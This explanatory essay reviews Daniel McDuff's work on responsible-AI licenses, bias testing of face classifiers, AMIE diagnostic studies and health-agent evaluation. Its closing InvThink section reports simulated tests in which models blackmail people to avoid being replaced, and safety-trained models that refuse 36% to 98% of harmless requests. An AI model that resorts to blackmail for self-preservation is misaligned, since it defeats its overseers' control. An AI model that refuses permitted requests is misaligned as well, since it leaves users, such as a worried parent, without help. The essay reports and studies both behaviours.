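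The biggest organizations did no better. Jewitt and colleagues examined 462 datasets and models from 15 prominent organizations and found both elements in seven. None of Google's 116 included the full license text. The audit suggests that even companies with large legal departments pay little attention to the paperwork on models. McDuff had told VentureBeat that "the risk is simply too high" for a company like Google or Microsoft to violate a code license. The audit doesn't refute him, since a company that leaves the license text out of its own model is not breaking anyone else's terms.

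Jewitt and colleagues also checked whether notices survive when someone else uses a model. They started with the few models that had complete documentation and followed 2,104 links from these to applications. The application kept the model's copyright notice in 121 cases, or 5.75%. Counting all the others as violations would probably overstate the problem. The researchers found the applications by looking for code that loads a model by name, and a program that fetches a model from Hugging Face when it runs may not be redistributing the model, so it might not need to include a notice.

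The audit left out RAILs, so their users may be more or less careful than the ones it covered. The finding is still a problem for RAIL, because use restrictions apply to people who only run a model as well as to those who redistribute it, and neither group can follow the restrictions if the terms are lost before the model reaches them. Hugging Face could fix part of this with little effort by adding the full license text to a repository whenever a developer selects a license label. This would help RAIL more than another catalog of clauses.

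### The dispute over openness

Defenders of open source object to use restrictions even when they are plainly visible. In the Open Source Initiative's webinar with McDuff and Contractor, some argued against diluting the term "open source" and said that models with use restrictions need another name, such as "responsible source". The open-source community values the freedom to run software for any purpose, which an OpenRAIL withholds.

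In 2025 McDuff and colleagues accepted that their licenses contradict this freedom. They replied that they use the names RAIL and OpenRAIL to distinguish these licenses from open source, and that behavioral-use clauses are optional for developers. This position is more modest than McDuff's statement to VentureBeat a year earlier that "we think these licenses are a necessity".

The reply to the complaint about names is weaker than it seems. The 2024 paper says that the word "open" has mattered to developers who want to emphasize that others can treat their work "much like other open source code". So the word attracts developers partly by suggesting the resemblance that the Open Source Initiative objects to. "Responsible source" would be a clearer name. The argument about choice is stronger, because the public benefits when a developer releases a model with restrictions instead of keeping it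 private. The objection is much stronger when the developer would otherwise have released the model under the MIT license.

### Developers who changed their terms

Several developers have moved between the two approaches. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model with behavioral-use clauses but its R1 reasoning model under the MIT license. The Allen Institute for AI first published Dolma, a large collection of training text, under its own license with use restrictions. It later switched to a license without them, which let it release the OLMo models trained on Dolma under Apache 2.0. Restrictions on a dataset can therefore limit how openly a developer shares what it builds from that data.

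According to McDuff and colleagues, Stable Diffusion began with behavioral-use restrictions, switched to an open-source license and then returned to a RAIL. They do not say which versions they mean, though Stable Diffusion 2, at least, had use restrictions. They think such changes show that developers are struggling with the uncertainty of clauses that nobody has standardized or tested in court.

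The most important departure since then came from McDuff's employer, Google, which released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 in April 2026. These were the first Gemma models with an open-source license. In its announcement, *Gemma 4* (2026), Google said people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants. It promised developers they could now build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service". Older versions remain under Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*.

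Google's reason is awkward for the RAIL initiative because McDuff and his co-authors also think that confusing terms put developers off. They propose standardizing the restrictions, but Google removed them and used a license that developers already understood. The 2025 survey, apparently the latest count of license shares, predates this change. If people who build on Gemma 4 keep its license, the share of new models with use restrictions will probably fall further.

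However, Google has kept restrictions on its medical models. On December 3, 2026, it released MedGemma 2, which *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) presents as a model for building clinical tools that run on servers or offline devices. The model is based on Gemma 4 but does not use its license, according to *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* (Faisal, 2026). Developers must accept Google's terms for health models and a separate list of prohibited uses before they can download it from Hugging Face.

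Those terms, Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use*, work much like a RAIL. Anyone who distributes the model or a derivative must include the use restrictions as an enforceable part of their own agreement and give recipients a copy of the terms. Like BLOOM's license, the terms restrict the weights but leave the source code under Apache 2.0. A developer who breaks the terms can lose the license and must then delete every copy, including derivatives. Google also reserves the right to restrict use remotely, but this would be difficult on an offline phone in a rural clinic.

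Some conditions protect patients, such as the duty to seek approval from health regulators where it applies. Another mainly protects Google by forbidding any use that could lead a regulator to treat the company as the manufacturer of a medical device. A standard catalog probably wouldn't include that clause, but a company with Google's legal risks would be unlikely to release a medical model without it.

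## Testing models for bias and for use in health

Someone has to find out where a model fails before a license can limit it to the uses it handles well. McDuff has worked on finding these failures since at least 2018, first in software that analyzes faces and later in language models for health.

### Searching for errors with generated faces

Developers can miss errors when their test photographs mostly show the same kinds of people. In MS-Celeb-1M, a widely used face dataset, over 75% of the people are men and almost half are from North America or Western Europe. In 2018 McDuff and two colleagues tested face detectors on computer-graphics faces, but detailed 3D models of many different people are slow and expensive to build. In *Characterizing Bias in Classifiers using Generative Models* (2019), McDuff, Ma and colleagues instead used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a neural network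 that learns to make new images resembling its training photographs. They trained it on 20,000 pictures, split evenly between men and women from four groups they called Black, South Asian, Northeast Asian and White.

The test runs as a loop. The GAN generates a face of a chosen race and gender, and the researchers send it to the classifier being tested, which tries to detect a face and classify its gender. Because the researchers know which gender they requested, they can check the answer without paying anyone to label the image. An optimizer then uses the results so far to choose the race and gender of the next face.

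The optimizer looks for the attributes θ that maximize

*L* = (1 − α) *C* + α *D*

Here *C* is 1 if the classifier gets the face wrong and 0 otherwise. *D* is the distance between θ and the closest example the search has already found, minᵢ ‖Θᵢ − θ‖. The weight α is between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the search favor groups it has not yet tried over groups where it has found errors. The researchers used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results, estimates how uncertain its predictions are for each θ, and picks the next test accordingly. This saves queries when errors are rare.

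They tested two commercial services, from IBM and SightEngine, with 400 generated images in each trial. The error rates were:

| Service and task | Black | South Asian | Northeast Asian | White | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, finding a face | 16.9% | 7.63% | 3.96% | 3.8% | 11.3% | 2.27% |
| IBM, gender | 9.00% | 2.13% | 20.0% | 1.87% | 15.8% | 0.27% |
| SightEngine, finding a face | 0% | 0% | 0.53% | 0% | 0.21% | 0% |
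| SightEngine, gender | 3.39% | 0.74% | 5.85% | 1.38% | 5.14% | 0% |

IBM's service missed Black faces more than four times as often as White ones. According to the paper's discussion, both services failed significantly more often on African and South Asian faces. The figures do not support this, because SightEngine found every Black and South Asian face, and its gender errors were lowest for South Asians.

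McDuff and colleagues report that the optimizer found almost 50% more errors than random sampling, and that α = 0.6 worked best. But the chart comparing the two methods uses α = 1, which removes the classifier's errors from the formula. Either the formula or the caption is probably wrong.

They also trained their own gender classifier on 14,000 unevenly distributed photographs, and it was 81% accurate. Adding 800 generated faces of the kind it got wrong raised its accuracy to 87%, while a classifier trained on balanced photographs reached 92%.

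### Whether the generator can be trusted

A GAN may generate a man's face when it was meant to generate a woman's, and the test would then count a classifier's correct answer as an error. McDuff and colleagues therefore checked the generator first. Five crowd workers labeled the gender and rated the quality of 400 generated faces, and the majority disagreed with the intended gender in seven cases, or 1.75%. That is far too few to explain IBM's 15.8% error rate on men. Poor image quality probably doesn't explain the missed Black faces either, since the workers gave the lowest average quality rating to faces of White men.

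The workers did not label race, so this check does not show that the GAN drew race as reliably as gender. It also does not rule out differences in hairstyle, lighting or makeup between the generated groups. Earlier audits with real photographs had found more gender errors on women, the opposite of the result here. McDuff and colleagues suggest that bangs, makeup and a lack of facial hair may have led the services to classify some men as women. If so, differences in hair may explain part of the apparent racial difference in the table.

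The peer reviewers at NeurIPS 2019, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, had other objections. One wrote that an elaborate search was "most likely an overkill" because four groups and two genders make only eight combinations. An auditor could test a few hundred faces from each. The same reviewer asked why the authors needed a GAN when they could have searched their real photographs. In the published version, they reply that the search found gender errors at a 16% higher rate with generated faces, partly because it eventually ran out of real photographs in the groups where the classifier failed. The objection about the eight combinations is harder to answer. The search would be much more useful if the auditor also varied age, lighting and expression, which the authors left for later work.

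Other researchers soon tried to separate race from everything that comes with it in a photograph. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias* (2020) argues that measurements of bias depend on the test set, and uses matched generated faces. If two faces differ only in skin tone and the classifier fails on one of them, skin tone is the likely cause. This is a better use of synthetic faces than searching for failures in unmatched ones. Image generators have improved greatly since 2019, so picture quality is now a smaller obstacle for auditors, but they still have to check that only the tested attribute changed. The error rates are out of date, since they describe two products as they were in 2019.

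### Diagnosing published cases

At Google, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could write differential diagnoses, which are lists of conditions that could explain a patient's illness, and help doctors write better ones. This was a harder kind of test, because the right answer may be a rare disease. McDuff is the first of 28 authors on the study, *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, published in *Nature*. The model, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), was a version of Google's PaLM 2 with extra training on medical questions, conversations and record summaries.

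The researchers used 302 case reports published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2013 and 2023. Twenty internal medicine doctors with a median of nine years' experience read the cases, two to each case. Both doctors first wrote their own lists of possible diagnoses without help. One then revised their list using internet search and medical references, while the other could also use AMIE. A specialist who knew the full case then rated all the lists without knowing who or what had written them.

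| Source of the list | Correct diagnosis ranked first | Correct diagnosis in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without help | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Doctors with search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Doctors with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

AMIE mostly helped doctors think of more possible diagnoses. Doctors who used it added the correct diagnosis in 73 cases and dropped it in 11, while those with search added it in 37 and dropped it in 12. But AMIE was hardly better than search at helping doctors rank the correct diagnosis first.

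The doctors who used AMIE also did worse than AMIE alone. McDuff and colleagues think one reason is anchoring, in which the doctors tended to stick to the list they had already written. Some doctors said their follow-up questions could lead AMIE toward conclusions the evidence did not support. This complicates the case for license clauses that allow medical advice only under professional supervision, because a supervisor can reject correct advice as well as catch mistakes.

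The comparison between AMIE and the doctors was mostly fair. AMIE always gave ten diagnoses while the doctors gave a median of six, but shortening its list to match the doctor's made no real difference. The doctors could see images and tables that AMIE could not. Some of the published cases might have been in AMIE's original training data, so the researchers separately analyzed 56 cases with no sign of overlap. AMIE's top-ten accuracy on these was 55.4%, only slightly lower than on the full set. However, the study first appeared as a preprint in 2023, and the model is now several generations old.

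Case reports can't show how well a model would do in ordinary care. Their editors choose unusual illnesses and publish them as puzzles, with enough clues for a specialist to reach the answer. AMIE received a clear account of about 1,000 words, already put together by someone else. A doctor with a new patient has to choose what to ask, notice what the patient leaves out, and judge whether a headache needs a scan or only rest. A model that suggests ten rare diseases for every headache might do well on the puzzles but cause many needless tests in a clinic. McDuff and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and say they are "very cautious" about AMIE as a standalone tool.

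### AMIE in a clinic

A later version of AMIE interviewed real patients at a Boston hospital, in a study published in *The Lancet* in October 2026. McDuff did not co-write the preprint, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026). This version used Gemini 2.5 Pro with no special medical training. Patients typed answers to its questions up to five days before an urgent primary care appointment. AMIE then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript and a summary.

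A physician watched every chat live and could stop it if, for example, the patient became very distressed or the advice looked dangerous. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), 98 of the 114 enrolled patients completed both the chat and the appointment. The physicians never stopped a chat for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six and noted one made-up statement. Doctors who read the transcript found that it helped them prepare for 33 of 44 visits.

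This is encouraging, but no stops in about 100 chats is still consistent with a true stop rate of up to 3%, which would be a lot of patients in a large health system. The physicians also corrected mistakes with the patient right after the chat, so the study can't show what patients would have done with the uncorrected advice.

The preprint reports that AMIE's list included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. This is much higher than in the *Nature* study, as expected with more ordinary illnesses and a newer model. The figure may also be slightly inflated. The treating doctor received AMIE's list before the visit, and Brodeur and colleagues took the final diagnosis from the patient's chart eight weeks later. If the list influenced the doctor's diagnosis, the two were more likely to match.

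Independent raters, who did not know which plans came from AMIE, found its diagnoses similar to the doctors' and its treatment plans similarly safe. They rated the doctors' plans as more practical and better value for money. All the patients were adults whose records gave English as their main language, and they needed a computer rather than a phone to take part. The researchers excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints, so the results provide little evidence about the people for whom a mistake could be most serious.

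Google announced the result under the headline *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). The study had no comparison group, so it can't establish that AI could improve those relationships. It does show that the system can take a history from a real patient under close supervision, which tests on published cases could not have shown.

### Rating a personal health agent

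Much health advice concerns sleep, exercise and diet, where there may be no final diagnosis to check an answer against. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025), listed in the online bibliography of McDuff's papers, describes a system for answering questions on these topics. One agent analyzes the user's data, another supplies medical knowledge and a third acts as a coach, while an orchestrator coordinates them. Someone who asks why they sleep badly after evening runs may need all three agents.

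The system's designers say they do not intend to replace health professionals, but they describe their approach as "intentionally blurring the lines between consumer wellness and clinical knowledge domains". A license clause on medical advice would be hard to apply to such a system, because a single conversation could move from bedtime habits to a heart condition.

In *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps*, Diaz (October 2026) reported on a *Nature* study of a Google health agent. The agent did better than Gemini on personal health tasks, but 17% of its summaries had safety gaps. It sounds like the agent McDuff helped to describe, but it may be a different system, and he may not have worked on the *Nature* study.

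The 17% is also hard to interpret without knowing what the raters counted as a gap. Failing to suggest a routine checkup is much less serious than telling someone to stop taking their heart medication. *A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models* (2025), another of McDuff's papers, proposes replacing broad rating scales with yes-or-no questions.

Suppose a watch has recorded several episodes of irregular heartbeat, and an agent summarizes the data for its owner. If raters score the summary's safety from 1 to 5, one might give it a 4 because everything in it is true, and another a 2 because it never mentions seeing a doctor. It would be better to ask whether the summary mentions the irregular heartbeat and whether it tells the owner to get it checked. The raters are more likely to agree on those questions, and the developer learns what to fix. But somebody has to think of the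 right questions in advance, and a danger nobody thought of won't affect the score.

In the differential-diagnosis study, specialists rated how "appropriate" each list of possible diagnoses was from 1 to 5 and recorded whether it contained the correct one. The second question is clearer, but McDuff and colleagues concede that people can disagree about whether a diagnosis is specific enough to count. Only one specialist reviewed each case, so the study could not measure how often specialists would disagree.

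### Reasoning about harm before answering

Tests like these find bad answers after a model has given them. In *InvThink*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent such answers by having the model think about what could go wrong before answering. McDuff and MIT's Hae Won Park are the paper's two senior authors.

The model first lists ways in which an answer could cause harm, then explains the consequences of each, and finally writes an answer under rules meant to avoid those harms. If a user asks whether they can double their dose of a painkiller, the model might list liver damage as a possible harm, add that symptoms can take days to appear, and set a rule that the answer must include the maximum daily dose. In symbols, the model generates *z* = (*H*, *A*, *M*), where *H* is the harms, *A* is their analysis and *M* is the rules for mitigation, and then generates an answer from both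 the question and *z*.

A developer can put these instructions in the prompt or train the model to follow them. For training, Kim and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write examples of the three steps, with an average of 2.4 harms per question, and fine-tuned smaller models on these examples. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes four responses to each question and learns to favor the better ones. The reward depends only on how safe the final answer is, not on the quality of the reasoning before it.

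They tested InvThink on multiple-choice safety questions, on 2,652 harmful requests in medicine, law and finance, and in simulated companies where a model might blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. Three AI judges scored the harmfulness of responses to the professional requests from 1 to 5. The InvThink prompt alone lowered the average score across three small open models from 3.22 to 2.19, compared with 2.62 for an ordinary instruction to be safe. One of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had also written the training examples, but InvThink still came first when the other two judged it.

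Ordinary safety training with reinforcement learning had already lowered one model's score, that of Qwen-3-8B, from 3.12 to 1.62. The fully trained version scored 1.22, so most of the improvement did not depend on InvThink. In the simulated companies, the fully trained models took no harmful actions in 100 trials per run, though the untrained versions had taken them only 4% to 7% of the time. Qwen-3-8B's average on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 61% to 63%, although safety training often makes models worse at other tasks. This small gain comes from a single run, so it may be due to chance.

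A model can get an excellent score on the harmful requests by refusing everything, so Kim and colleagues also tested a separate set of harmless requests. The fully trained Qwen-3-8B refused 36% of them, and still refused 32% after they added a penalty for unnecessary refusals. This would be a real problem in a health tool. A parent who asks how many tablets are dangerous for a toddler needs an answer quickly, but a model may refuse because of the possible harm in the question.

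Kim and colleagues also ran a good test of their central idea. They rewrote 23,063 training examples to list positive goals instead of harms, keeping the prompts, structure and length the same. A model fine-tuned on the goals was just as safe as one fine-tuned on the harms. This suggests that listing harms may not be what makes the method work, at least at this stage of training. But both models also refused 98% of harmless requests, and models that refuse nearly everything will look equally safe whatever they were trained to list. A fairer comparison would repeat the experiment with reinforcement learning, which Kim and colleagues leave for future work.
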